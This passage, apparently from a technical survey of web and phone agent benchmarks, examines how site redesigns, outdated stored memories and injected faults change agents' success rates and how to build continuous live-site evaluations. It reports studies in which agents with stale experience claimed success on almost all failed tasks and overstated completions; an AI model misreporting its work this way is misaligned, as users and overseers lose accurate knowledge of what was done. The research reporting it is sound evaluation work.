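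In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on milder changes. They built six simple browser apps, including a calendar and a shop, and set 15 short tasks. Each app came in four looks: the default, a dark theme, a black-and-white theme and one with a hard-to-read font. GPT-4o's average score over all tasks ranged from 78% to 84% depending on the look, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 69% to 77%. UI-TARS, a small model that takes only screenshots as input, averaged 41% on the default and 5% on the dark theme.

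The two larger models look much more stable, but they also received the accessibility tree, which doesn't change when the colours do. We therefore can't tell how much of their stability comes from being stronger. Kimi-VL, a small model with the same two inputs, still ranged from 12% to 29%, so text input doesn't fully prevent instability.

Success rates on individual tasks varied far more in this study. When Ullrich and colleagues also changed the apps' text, Claude Sonnet 4's success at forwarding a message ranged from 20% to 100%. Each percentage probably comes from only a few attempts, so chance may explain much of the range.

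A strong agent's losses can also look small simply because its score is high. With the accessibility tree, Qwen-3 VL 8B fell from 27.5% to 19.4% between versions 4 and 5. Its odds, meaning successes per failure, fell from 0.38 to 0.24, or by a factor of 0.63. Suppose the same redesign had the same effect on the odds of an agent that starts at 95%:

odds before = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19

odds after = 19 × 0.63 = 12

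score after = 12 / 13 = 92%

The agent loses only three points, but its failures rise by about half, from 5% to nearly 8%. Nobody knows whether the effect on the odds is the same for strong and weak agents, but the example shows that a narrower range in percentage points wouldn't prove that strong agents cope better with interface changes.

An agent that scores higher on clean pages won't necessarily handle interface changes better. *RealGUINoise* (2026) adds disturbances to interfaces. Every agent did worse there than on clean pages, and some agents with identical clean-page scores performed very differently once disturbances were added.

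Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*, have built almost exactly the test that our hotel example needs. Their six imitation sites, all in Russian, include a hotel search where one setting replaces the pop-up calendar with a box for typing the date. The instructions and the conditions for success stay the same. The benchmark has 82 tasks that differ from an original in exactly one control, and the researchers define the effect of a control as:

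sensitivity = success on the original tasks − success on the same tasks with the new control

The published scores for 24 combinations of model and harness, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, pool results from the originals and the variants, so the sensitivity of these newer agents to interface changes remains unreported. Anyone with the separate results could calculate it without running new tests.

### Desktop programs that became easier for agents

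Interface changes can also help an agent. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) wrote or collected 255 tasks for six desktop programs: Writer (documents), Impress (slides), Inkscape (drawing), Blender (3D scenes), FreeCAD (engineering design) and QGIS (maps). They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on four releases of each program, with the same agent software, starting files, time limit and checks. They excluded tasks that were impossible in any of the four releases. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts passed.

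The newest release beat the oldest for both models on all six programs. The table gives the gains for two of them.

| Program | Model | Oldest release | Newest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| QGIS (3.10 and 3.44) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 65% |
| QGIS (3.10 and 3.44) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 69% |
| Impress | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 52% |
| Impress | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40% | 58% |

In one QGIS task, the agent must make a map that groups countries by GDP in bands of equal width. In version 3.10, the agent had to work out 11 bands and build each one separately, and it failed after 33 turns. Version 3.44 has an operation that creates all the bands from a single width, and the same agent finished in 11 turns. Over the four releases, the number of ready-made operations in QGIS grew from 272 to 440, and their descriptions became about 20% longer.

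Shorter routes give an agent fewer chances to go wrong. On QGIS tasks that Haiku solved in every release, the average number of operations fell from 30.4 to 21.2. If each operation had an independent 95% chance of working, the chance of completing them all would rise from 21% (0.95^30.4) to 34% (0.95^21.2). Agents can notice and fix mistakes, so this calculation only illustrates the size of the effect. The explanation fits less well for DeepSeek on the newest version of Writer, where its success rate rose even though it spent 28% more turns finding out what the program could do.

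The agents worked by writing code that calls the programs' functions, without seeing windows or menus, so the results apply only partly to browsers. A new icon, a darker theme or a pop-up advert would not have affected these agents. The findings about the number of steps and the clarity of labels should carry over. For example, an agent that reads the accessibility tree has an easier job if a booking site merges three pages into one or labels an unnamed icon "Free cancellation".

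Developers add functions to a desktop program to save its users work, but a shop may add adverts and offers that make a purchase take longer. In Ishmam and Marino's shop, which imitates real ones, the average page went from 25 links, buttons and fields in version 4 to nearly 35 in version 5. This may partly explain why text-reading agents did worse on the shop's newest historical designs, while agents did better on the newest desktop releases.

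Both experiments also test recent models on old interfaces, many of which the models could have seen in training. An agent in use instead faces redesigns that appear after its training has ended. The 2001 designs were similarly unfamiliar to the agents that read screenshots, but they are also plainly worse by today's standards, so the effects of unfamiliarity and poor design are hard to separate.

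### Testing on a site's real releases

The best way to measure how a few months of change affect an agent would be to test it on versions that a site's developers released. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026), a study of agents on phones, points out that most tests of robustness use artificial or temporary changes instead. Companies rarely let anyone run an old version of a commercial site, but earlier releases of open-source web applications such as GitLab remain available. A tester can install several of them, load the same data into each and run the same tasks.

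*WebEvolve* (Ge, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a student project, tested this on a small scale by running Qwen3-VL-8B on four releases of Linkding, a bookmark manager. The model scored 81.8% on the oldest release and 86.4% on each of the other three. Each release had 22 tasks, so the difference is a single task, and the result is compatible with either no effect or a fairly large one.

A larger test would also have to avoid checks that rely on page addresses. On the project's imitation of Amazon, the agent reached the shopping cart but failed the task because the check looked for the word "basket" in an address that didn't contain it.

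## What happens when an agent reuses steps recorded on an older version?

An agent that reuses steps recorded on an older version of a site can do worse than one with no records. In tests on a new version of GitLab, a web application for managing software projects, two kinds of agent completed 20% to 30% fewer tasks with memories from an older version than with none.

### Why agents keep records of past work

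The agents Ishmam and Marino tested had no notes from earlier visits to a site. An agent that makes the same kind of booking every day can save time and avoid mistakes by keeping notes. In *REBASE*, Wu, Huang and Zhao (2026) tested a small model that operates phone apps. It completed 47.7% of tasks with no saved experience, and about 93% when it could replay steps recorded on the current version of each app.

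An agent can save its experience in several forms. On the hotel site, it might store the selector for the free-cancellation filter, or a script that runs the whole search. It might also keep a written workflow ("choose the dates, open the filters, tick free cancellation") or a general lesson, such as applying filters before sorting by price.

Stored selectors and scripts can break when a page's code changes, as automated tests do. Written notes depend less on that code, but they can still lead the agent to a menu's old location.

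### Old memories on new versions of GitLab

In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) ran the same 180 tasks on GitLab 15.7, 16.11 and 18.9. They upgraded using GitLab's own procedure, so the projects, users and issues stayed the same. All the agents used GPT-5.3 Codex but stored experience in different ways. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) turns past runs into written workflows and adds the relevant ones to the model's instructions. ReasoningBank does the same with short lessons about strategy. SKILL.nb, the researchers' own method, stores workflows whose steps can include code.

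Each method first worked through the tasks on version 15.7, saving its experience. The researchers then froze that memory and restored it before every task on the newer versions, so nothing the agent learned on those versions carried over to the next task. For comparison, each method also started with an empty memory on each version. The table gives success rates in per cent. The rounded figures for 15.7 come from the GitLab part of the researchers' main benchmark run.

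| Method | 15.7, fresh start | 16.11, fresh start | 16.11, old memory | 18.9, fresh start | 18.9, old memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 40 | 48.3 | 33.9 | 48.9 | 34.4 |
| ReasoningBank | 45 | 51.7 | 41.1 | 50.0 | 38.9 |
| SKILL.nb | 54 | 61.7 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 61.7 |

On version 18.9, the old memory cut AWM's successes from 88 to 62 and ReasoningBank's from 90 to 70. SKILL.nb's successes rose from 110 to 111, or 0.6 points.

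When started fresh, all three methods did better on the newer versions, so the site change alone helped, probably because the newer page code is easier to work with. To see a project's history in version 15.7, an agent had to click a link labelled "48 Commits". Version 16.11 has a button labelled "History", and 18.9 adds a `data-testid` attribute that identifies it. Judging from the logs, the old memories seem to have hurt because they contained details of the old pages, such as element identifiers and positions.

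The loss was nearly the same on GitLab 16.11 as on the much later 18.9, so it didn't grow steadily with the age of the memory. GitLab 16.0 introduced a new navigation menu, and that one redesign may have caused most of the loss.

The agents that started fresh could save notes from the new version as they worked, so the gap combines the harm from old notes with the lack of new ones. The old notes came from the same 180 tasks, though, which should have helped the agents that used them. An agent with no memory would have separated these effects, but the researchers didn't run one on the newer versions.

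Chance also makes the results less certain. If we treat two runs of 180 tasks as independent, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of error of about ten points, though the true margin is probably smaller because both runs used the same tasks. ReasoningBank's drop on 18.9 is only just larger than ten points, and the test could have missed a moderate loss for SKILL.nb.

Scores also fell in a larger test reported in *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026), but the cause is less clear. Four methods learned skills on one version or theme of GitLab, the online-shop system Magento and the publishing system WordPress, and were then tested on another. Their success rates fell by 6 to 17 points over 355 tasks, but those figures don't separate the effect of outdated skills from the effect of a harder site. One method, ASI, lost 12 points. On the new version it used a stored skill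 only about once in ten tasks, and about 14% of those uses failed, so most of its loss probably came from something other than outdated skills.

### How SKILL.nb checks its stored steps

SKILL.nb saves each workflow as a notebook, a file that mixes text with code that can run. Every step has a goal, plain-language instructions and two checks, and some steps also have code. The agent carries out a step like this:

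1. A program checks that the current page is what the step expects. If it isn't, the agent tries to fix the mismatch, and the step fails if it can't.
2. If the step has stored code, the agent runs it.
3. A second check looks at the result. When the step is to open GitLab's form for proposing a code change, this check looks for the right address, the heading "New merge request" and the menus for choosing branches.
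4. If the result fails the check, the agent follows the plain-language instructions instead. If those fail too, it works from the goal alone.
5. Once a quarter of the steps have caused trouble, the agent makes a new plan for the rest of the task.

A separate process decides what to change in the saved workflow. It tests each proposed repair, for example against records of past runs, before saving it. A step gets code only after enough successful runs support it, and goes back to plain-language instructions if the code needs repairing too often. A whole workflow comes up for retirement when its repairs become too expensive. El Hattami and colleagues measure this by the amount of text, in tokens, that the model reads and writes during repairs:

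burden of a step = tokens spent on its repairs / tokens spent on the costliest single repair on record, up to a maximum of 1

burden of the workflow = average burden of its steps

Suppose a four-step workflow has one step with a burden of 1 and three that have never needed repair. The workflow's burden is 0.25. It stays in use at a retirement threshold of 0.50, one of the fixed settings the researchers tried, but comes up for review at their stricter setting of 0.25. The cap keeps a single bad step from causing a long workflow to be retired.

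The checks and fallbacks are a more likely explanation for the GitLab result than the repair and retirement rules, which can't explain it because the researchers discarded all saved changes after each task. On 258 difficult tasks, SKILL.nb succeeded 38.4% of the time, but only 32.6% without the checks and 31.0% when it could use only code. This evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't repeat these comparisons on the newer versions of GitLab.

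### Failures that go unnoticed

The REBASE tests used nine Android apps, each in two versions. When the phone agent reused steps recorded on the old version, its success rate on the new one was 37.6%, about ten points lower than without recorded steps. The loss averaged 8.4 points when the update moved elements around and 12.7 points when it added a dialog or permission prompt. Losses from updates that renamed elements or changed the number of steps fell between these two.

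For each app, the researchers chose the next release that changed a screen along a recorded path, so these losses don't represent typical updates. The agent also used a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and a stronger one might recover more often.

The old steps often failed silently. In 62.2% of executions, a step that the update had broken still matched an element. The agent clicked it, reached the wrong screen, and didn't detect the problem until three steps later. Test scripts can fail in the same way.

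Wu and colleagues reduce this delay with two checks. The agent looks for the recorded element before it acts, then compares the resulting screen with the recorded one. If the screens don't match, it sends a description of the change to a stronger model, which generates a replacement step. With these checks and repairs, the success rate rose to 93.8%, about the same as with newly recorded steps. But the second check catches a wrong click only after the agent has made it, and on a booking site that click could submit a payment.

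An agent can also fail without detecting the problem. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, gave six models access to a simple calendar, task list and mail service, which the agents used through direct requests rather than web pages. In one test, an agent scheduled a meeting by putting the participants' names in a field called `attendees`. The researchers then renamed the field `guests`. The agent received the new definition but still wrote `attendees` for the next meeting. The calendar ignored the unknown field and created the meeting without participants, and the agent told the user that it had scheduled the meeting.

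Some agents noticed the change and ignored it. When the field for a meeting's length changed in a similar way, one model wrote, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

In the hardest version of the test, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. Agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time, those with valid experience always succeeded, and those with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time. Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience failed on most tasks, and they reported 347 of their 348 failures as successes. A judge that relied on an agent's closing message would have passed almost all of these failures.

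Telling the agents that the service had changed barely helped, raising success from 46% to 50%. Telling them to read back the saved result and correct any mistake raised success to 91%, but the task then took more than twice as many model calls as it normally needs.

Xu and colleagues made every change silent, so their results don't show how often real services accept outdated requests. But websites can fail in the same way. Suppose our hotel agent has saved a search page address that includes a setting for free cancellation. If the site renames that setting and ignores the old name, the page will load normally but also list hotels without free cancellation.

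### Changed appearance and changed workflow

How long a stored step lasts depends on how it describes the task. In *MAGNET*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes in appearance, where an element looks different but does the same thing, from changes in workflow, where the same goal requires different steps. Twitter's icon becoming an X is a change in appearance, while an app moving its currency setting to another menu is a change in workflow. Their phone agent has one memory for appearance changes, containing pictures of buttons with descriptions of what they do, and another for workflow changes, containing general steps for reaching a goal.

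This distinction helps explain the order of SKILL.nb's fallbacks. A redesigned button can break stored code while the written instructions remain correct. A new workflow can make both wrong, but the goal still applies. Written instructions can also go out of date when they describe particular pages too closely, as happened with the text stored by AWM and ReasoningBank.

Workflow changes are common in phone apps. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors*, compared 176 tasks in old and new versions of 20 popular apps and found that only 44% kept exactly the same steps. In the others, updates added or removed steps, moved the starting point, renamed controls or introduced distractions such as adverts. The 44% is measured per pair of versions, not per unit of time, so it doesn't give a half-life.

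The researchers also gave three fine-tuned models the correct steps from older versions, and all three did noticeably worse on the newer ones. As with *SkillShift-Bench*, the newer versions may simply have been harder.

One remedy is to train agents not to trust recorded steps automatically. Han and colleagues altered correct instructions, for example by deleting steps, changing the ending or substituting instructions for another task. They trained models to decide, before choosing an action, whether to follow all, part or none of the instructions. When the ending was wrong, an ordinary fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right action 3.7 percentage points less often than it did without instructions. With the new training, it chose the right action 8.2 points more often.

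The new training didn't always prevent harm. On tasks in AndroidWorld, a set of working Android apps, a mixture of correct and damaged instructions still lowered the success rate of the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B by 2.6 points after the new training, compared with 6.8 points after ordinary training.

### What a score should say about memory

An agent's memory can turn a gain into a loss. With fresh starts, AWM's successes rose from 72 of 180 on GitLab 15.7 to 88 on 18.9. With its old memory, it managed 62. A tester who compared only the first and last figures would see this:

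change in successes = effect of the new version + cost of the old memory

−10 = +16 − 26

The tester might conclude that the redesign had made GitLab harder for agents, when it had made GitLab easier. Testers who publish a score should therefore report whether the agent used stored experience, whether it could update that experience, and which version of the site the experience came from, or at least when it was recorded. The version matters because a week-old memory from before a redesign can be worse than a year-old memory of a site that hasn't changed.

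More experience also lowered success after a change. In the calendar, task and mail tests with complete documentation, the success rate fell from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten. Tests for this problem should also use the agent's own experience. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task by hand and included a step that checked the result, the agents copied that step and the problem almost disappeared, with 88% success.

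Letting an agent update its memory can help it adapt. Sun and colleagues started their agent with memories from another collection of apps and let it add new ones over three rounds of AndroidWorld tasks. Its success rate rose from 31.1% to 41.0%, while the share of retrieved workflows that came from the original memory fell to 26%. The percentages fit a total of 61 tasks, so the agent probably completed only six more tasks than before. It was also adapting to different apps, not to updates of the same ones.

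But an agent that updates its memory can also get worse while the sites stay the same. El Hattami and colleagues ran the 812 tasks of WebArena-Verified, a corrected version of WebArena, five times on unchanged replicas, varying the wording and starting pages. AWM's score fell from 46.4% to 39.4% and ReasoningBank's from 49.8% to 45.2%, while SKILL.nb's rose from 53.7% to 55.7%. On a live site, a tester could easily mistake these two declines for the effect of changes to the site.

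To keep an agent unchanged between tests, a tester therefore has to freeze its memory too. A frozen memory still goes out of date as websites change, so it helps to also test a second copy of the agent with its memory emptied before each task. If only the copy with the old memory gets worse, the stored experience is the likely cause, and recording it again may fix the problem.

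## Can injected faults stand in for real site changes?

Injected faults can show which problems an agent handles badly, but nobody has shown that they predict how far its success rate will fall when real sites change. To inject faults, a tester takes a working benchmark and deliberately delays or blocks pages on their way to the browser, alters the page code, rewords labels or moves buttons. The tasks stay the same, so the drop in score measures the effect of the faults. The tester also doesn't have to wait months for a real redesign.

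### Breaking pages on the way to the browser

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) puts a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the agent and the site. Because web traffic is normally encrypted, the proxy keeps one encrypted connection to the browser and another to the site, which lets it read and change each page. The tester chooses the kind of fault and when it occurs, such as on the first visit to an address, on every third visit or at random. The agent and the site need no changes, so the method works on live sites as well as replicas.

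The researchers injected three kinds of fault:

- **Network error:** after a ten-second delay, the agent gets an error page.
- **Server error:** the site appears to answer with error code 500, which means that something went wrong on its side.
- **Slow scripts:** the page's JavaScript arrives ten seconds late, which can leave buttons or images broken.

A person would usually refresh the page in all three cases.

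Each benchmark had its own agent, and all three agents used GPT-4o. SteP attempted 660 WebArena tasks, and WebVoyager's agent attempted that benchmark's 643 tasks on live sites. A demonstration agent attempted the 112 tasks of REAL, a set of imitations of sites such as Amazon and Uber. Running the agents through the proxy without any faults did not lower their scores. The table gives success rates in per cent.

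| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, with fix | Server error | Server error, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager | 42 | 2 | 41 | 30 | 41 |

The fix was a short addition to the agent's instructions, which explained that pages sometimes fail temporarily and told the agent to refresh the page instead of using Google. WebVoyager's agent normally turns to Google when it meets an error. This limited the damage from server errors, but not from network errors. Kara and colleagues suggest that the model concluded the connection was broken and declared the task impossible. That can't be the whole explanation, because runs with network errors averaged 24 steps, compared with 17 without faults, which means many of them must have been long.

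On REAL, network errors shortened the average run from 18.6 steps to 6.3, which suggests that the agent gave up early. With the new instruction, the average rose to 19.0 steps, but the agent passed only four tasks, one fewer than before. It may have failed to recover because it didn't recognise the error page as a temporary fault. Qwen2.5-VL, another model tested on REAL with the same instruction, refreshed pages 90 times under server errors but only twice under network errors.

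The 40-point loss on WebVoyager therefore came mostly from a missing instruction, which a developer could add in a minute. The same instruction didn't help on REAL. The agents, sites and tasks all differed, so we can't tell which of them explains the different result, but a loss measured in one setup may not apply to another. The software that controls the browser also matters. Script delays of more than five seconds hurt the two agents that used Playwright, while WebVoyager's agent, which used Selenium, handled delays of up to 30 seconds.

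Training can also change the loss. In the published version of *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on runs that recovered from injected faults. Its recovery rate rose by a relative 88.9%, which would, for example, take a rate of 30% to 57%.

These faults also differ from site drift because they can happen on any day and leave the site unchanged. If 5% of page loads fail in both January and December, the failures lower both scores equally and cause no decay. Many published scores also exclude such failures. For example, the evaluation in *Fara-7B* (2025) restarted a task up to five times if the connection dropped or a page timed out.

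### Moved buttons, pop-ups and double clicks

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the sites themselves. They used AI to generate ten working websites, including a shop, an email service and a restaurant booking site, and wrote 149 tasks for them. Eight models, given both screenshots and page code, attempted every task on the clean sites and under six kinds of disturbance.

The scores in this table are the percentage of checkpoints passed. A checkpoint is a milestone such as reaching the right page or filling in a form, so an agent can score 50% without finishing any task.

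| Setting | What changes | Average of eight models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 54 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| Page code | Split text, hidden decoys, altered attributes | 50 | 49.6 | 51.5 |
| Appearance | Resized text, rotated or moved elements | 46 | 49.1 | 41.6 |
| Failed actions | Clicks and text entries fail 35% of the time | 46 | 45.5 | 47.7 |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43 | 39.8 | 42.3 |
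| Double click, with notice | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page explains this | 31 | 29.0 | 39.0 |
| Double click, no notice | The same, without the explanation | 26 | 23.4 | 28.9 |

Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in every setting, so the disturbances left the tasks possible.

When a button needed a double click, a single click only selected it, and many agents just kept single-clicking. Without a notice, the number of repeated actions across all runs rose from 1,599 on the clean sites to 4,874. One agent repeated the same action 92 times in a row in a run capped at 100 steps. Agents also overestimated their success, at worst claiming 5.3 completed tasks for every one they actually completed.

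An average over all six disturbances would be a poor forecast for real sites, because the two double-click settings account for about three fifths of the total loss and ordinary websites rarely start to require double clicks. The mix of disturbances also affects how agents compare. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did almost equally well on the clean sites, but Claude lost 13 points when the sites' appearance changed, while GPT-5.2 lost only six. With the announced double-click rule, GPT-5.2 lost 27 points and Claude lost 16.

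### From sensitivity to expected loss

A fault test measures how sensitive an agent is to a disturbance that the tester chose. To estimate how much its score will fall, we also need to know how often each kind of change occurs:

expected loss = Σ (share of tasks affected × points lost on affected tasks)

The next table applies this formula to three of the disturbances. The losses come from Bai and colleagues, but the shares are invented.

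| Change | Share of tasks affected in a year | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved or resized elements | 30% | 0.30 × 6.4 = 1.9 | 0.30 × 13.4 = 4.0 |
| New pop-ups | 10% | 0.10 × 15.7 = 1.6 | 0.10 × 12.7 = 1.3 |
| Double clicks, with notice | 1% | 0.01 × 26.5 = 0.3 | 0.01 × 16.0 = 0.2 |
| Expected loss, in points | | 3.8 | 5.5 |

With these shares, GPT-5.2 would be expected to lose fewer points than Claude. If each change affected 10% of tasks instead, the expected losses would be 4.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 4.2 for Claude, so their order would reverse even though neither agent had changed.

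*ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test for agents that use software tools, gives each kind of fault its own probability, and these add up to roughly the overall failure rate that the tester wants. But the tester still has to justify the probabilities. Real frequencies could come from records of why test scripts break, such as the causes that Zhang, Yao and colleagues counted when they reran their Selenium scripts. Those counts include only changes that stopped a script, so they probably give too much weight to changes in page code and miss some changes that would confuse an agent.

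Adding up the losses also assumes that only one change affects each task at a time. Bai and colleagues tested their disturbances separately and acknowledge that several can occur together on real sites. A redesign that moves a search box and adds a pop-up could cause more failures than the two changes would separately if the pop-up covers the box. It could also cause fewer, because some tasks might fail under either change and would be counted twice in the sum.

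As with the rebuilt sites of different eras, a small average loss can hide many changes on individual tasks. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three small models could find an element on saved Mind2Web pages, before and after changing the pages. Restyling the pages and shuffling their elements changed 14.9% of the 4,680 results, but 378 got worse and 320 got better, for a net loss of 1.2 points. Zooming out to 70% changed about as many results (15.5%) but led to a net loss of 5.2 points.

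### How well imitations have worked in other fields

Computer vision researchers have directly compared artificial disturbances with real ones. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared how well each of several models identified roads, cars and other things in artificially damaged street photographs and in those taken in bad weather or at night. The correlation between the two results across models was 0.759, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

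For single types of damage, the results varied widely. The correlation was 0.867 between artificial and real snow, 0.349 between artificial and real fog, and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better (0.680) than artificial fog did. Evidently, an imitation can look right to a person and still be a poor test, so realism isn't enough to validate a fake redesign. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) likewise found that some selections of artificial damage were much better predictors than others.

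Software engineers have a similar practice called mutation testing, in which they insert small faults into a program to see whether its tests catch them. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* describes experiments with 357 real faults from five programs. Tests that caught more of the inserted faults also tended to catch more of the real ones. However, *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 inserted faults with 144 real ones by how many tests failed and why. Only about 10% of the inserted faults closely matched a real one, though about half of the real faults had at least one close match.

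Research in both fields supports using injected faults to compare models or sets of tests, if someone has checked the faults against real cases. But a high correlation doesn't show that injected faults lower scores by as much as real changes do. If real redesigns lowered every agent's score by three times as much as injected faults, the correlation could still be perfect.

### Checking predictions against real redesigns

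A proper validation for web agents would need four steps:

1. Save copies of many sites every week for a year, sort the changes by kind, and count how many tasks each kind affects.
2. Reproduce a random sample of those changes on replicas, and measure how much success several agents lose to each kind.
3. Use the frequencies and losses to predict each agent's total loss on a new group of live sites.
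4. Run the same agents, unchanged, before and after real redesigns of those sites, and compare the losses with the predictions.

Random sampling matters because one label can cover very different changes. Kara and colleagues found that agents usually dealt correctly with ordinary pop-ups that had a close button, but when a pop-up offered free bitcoin, the three models they tested clicked to accept on 87% to 98% of tasks. The pop-ups in *StressWeb* lowered scores by an average of 11 points. A forecast of the effect of pop-ups would therefore depend almost entirely on which kind the tester chose.

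In the REBASE tests, Wu and colleagues measured losses for different types of real app update, but not how common each type is. Ishmam and Marino checked that their rebuilt sites followed the web's long-term trends, such as the move away from table-based layouts. No study of web agents seems to have compared predicted losses with real ones.

The closest comparison comes from phone apps. *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 80 Chinese apps. In one part of the benchmark, every step had a 20% chance of a fault: an action that ran more than once or not at all, a slow page, or a pop-up. These faults cut the success rate of the agent M3A from 40.65% to 16.45%, while UI-TARS-1.5 fell only from 60.97% to 56.77%. Two months after building the benchmark, the researchers also tried the latest versions of the apps. Results changed by no more than 5%, far less than M3A's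 24-point drop.

The difference in frequency could explain this gap. The tasks take at least 5.6 steps on average, so the chance of meeting one or more faults is about 71% (1 − 0.8^5.6). M3A's loss of 24.2 points is therefore about 34 points per affected run (24.2 / 0.71). If app updates affected 10% of runs and did the same damage, M3A would lose only 3.4 points, which is within the observed range. But the 10% is a guess, and a permanently moved button may do more or less damage than a click that fails once. The researchers reported only the 5% limit for the new versions, not results for each agent, so we can't check whether M3A lost more than UI-TARS-1.5.

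## How should a continuous evaluation on live sites be built?

A continuous evaluation should test each new agent alongside a reference agent, which is kept unchanged and rerun at intervals. Both should attempt the same tasks on the same sites within the same few days. The change in the reference agent's score between runs shows how much the test conditions have shifted, and the gap between the two agents' scores shows how much better the new agent is.

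### One round, step by step

Each step of a round deals with a different reason why a score might change.

| Step | What it controls or detects |
|---|---|
| Fill in task templates with relative dates | Dates that have passed |
| Fix the location and browser | Differences in what a site sends to different visitors |
| Replay a known solution to each task | Expired tasks |
| Run the current and reference agents in the same days | Site drift, as opposed to changes in the agent |
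| Judge all runs promptly in the same way | Changes in grading |
| Audit the results that changed | Interface changes, blocks, judging errors and chance |
| Release a numbered version and keep the traces | Later edits to the tasks |

*Emergence WebVoyager* stores its dated tasks as templates. For a Bali hotel search, a script fills in dates 20 and 24 days after the test, so the dates are never in the past. Another task asked for locksmiths that are "open now", which made the answer depend on the time of day, so the auditors changed it to ask for locksmiths open at 10 a.m.

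Relative dates don't keep the difficulty exactly constant. If a task sets the date 20 days ahead, an agent tested on 5 November searches for 25 November, but an agent tested on 15 November searches for 5 December, which may take an extra click in a pop-up calendar. An agent tested on 5 December searches for rooms on Christmas Day. Testers can avoid holidays and save the final wording of each task.

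The browser may affect results as well as the location. Pan and colleagues measured 16.5% success for an agent using Chrome on Windows and 20.2% for the same agent using Firefox. Chance could explain the gap, but it is easy to use the same browser version in every round until sites stop supporting it. When an update becomes necessary, the tester can measure its effect by running the reference agent with both versions in the same round.

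In the replay check, a script repeats the recorded solution to each task to see whether the task is still possible. If the script fails, a person tries the task before anyone marks it as expired. When Pan and colleagues maintained their benchmark this way, repairing a task took about half as much human work as preparing it had. Replays are also useful before a task enters the benchmark. Yuan and colleagues replayed the solutions to 1,260 generated tasks on their replica sites, and 934 passed.

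The two agents should attempt each task within hours of each other, in random order. If the current agent always went first, its visits could trigger a CAPTCHA that only the reference agent would see. Both agents also need the same retry rule. Under the *Emergence WebVoyager* rules, for example, an agent doesn't get another attempt because of a bug in its own software.

Judging should happen promptly, before the saved answers go out of date. A reviewer then reads the record of every task whose result changed, plus a random sample of the rest, and labels the cause of each change. Rerunning a task a few times helps distinguish the effect of a site redesign from the agent's ordinary inconsistency.

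The release should include each task's exact wording and result, and the versions of the agent, browser and judge. Traces, which are the recorded actions and screenshots, let someone check a verdict later. *Emergence WebVoyager* also calls for a video, the completion time and the final answer. Published traces can leak answers, so testers may prefer to share them on request.

### Measuring a new agent's gain

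Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks in January, and the tester keeps a frozen copy of it as the reference agent. In November the copy passes 63. Six tasks have expired, including four that the copy passed in January, and the audit shows that redesigned pages made it fail three others it had passed. A new version of the agent, tested in the same week, passes 78.

change in the reference score = −4 (expired tasks) − 3 (interface changes) = −7

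apparent gain = 78 − 70 = 8

actual gain = 78 − 63 = 15

The apparent gain understates the real gain because the new agent took a harder test. In a real round, some results would also change by chance in both directions, so the audit's labels would rarely add up this exactly.

The new agent leads by 15 points on the sites as they are in November, but its lead in January could have been smaller. If it passes all three tasks that the redesigns broke for the old agent, and would also have passed the four that expired, it would have scored 82 in January and led by 12 points. The other three points of its November lead would then come from handling the redesigns better.

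### Choosing the reference agent

A tester who depends on a hosted model can't guarantee that the reference agent stays the same. Providers withdraw models, as OpenAI did with `computer-use-preview`. They can also change a model without changing its name, as Zhang and Esposito (2026) point out in *Reliability of AI Agents*. They studied an agent that conducts job interviews and found that its reliability shifted noticeably between logged software updates. Possible causes include changes by the provider, unlogged settings and a different mix of users.

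An open-weight model is safer because the tester can download and keep its files. The rest of the agent, including its software and memory, must also stay unchanged.

Many open-weight models are weaker than the best hosted ones, though, and a weak reference agent's scores can understate decay. If 10% of tasks expire at random, an agent that scored 80% loses eight points, while one that scored 30% loses three. Removing the expired tasks before comparing the agents solves this part of the problem.

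Interface changes are harder to correct for. How much a redesign hurts an agent depends partly on whether the agent reads text or screenshots, so the reference agent should receive pages in the same form as the current agent. It should also score high enough at the start for a decline to be measurable. A strong hosted model can serve as a second reference while it remains available. If both references' scores fall by similar amounts, the choice of reference probably doesn't affect the result much.

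When a reference agent needs replacing, the tester should run both the old and new agents in at least one round. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether a difference between rounds came from the sites or from the new agent.

### What to do with expired tasks

Benchmark developers handle expired tasks in different ways. This table shows the scores, in per cent, that three policies would give in the example above. For the second policy, suppose that the old agent passes four of the six replacement tasks and the new agent passes five.

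| Policy | Old agent, January | Old agent, November | New agent, November |
|---|---|---|---|
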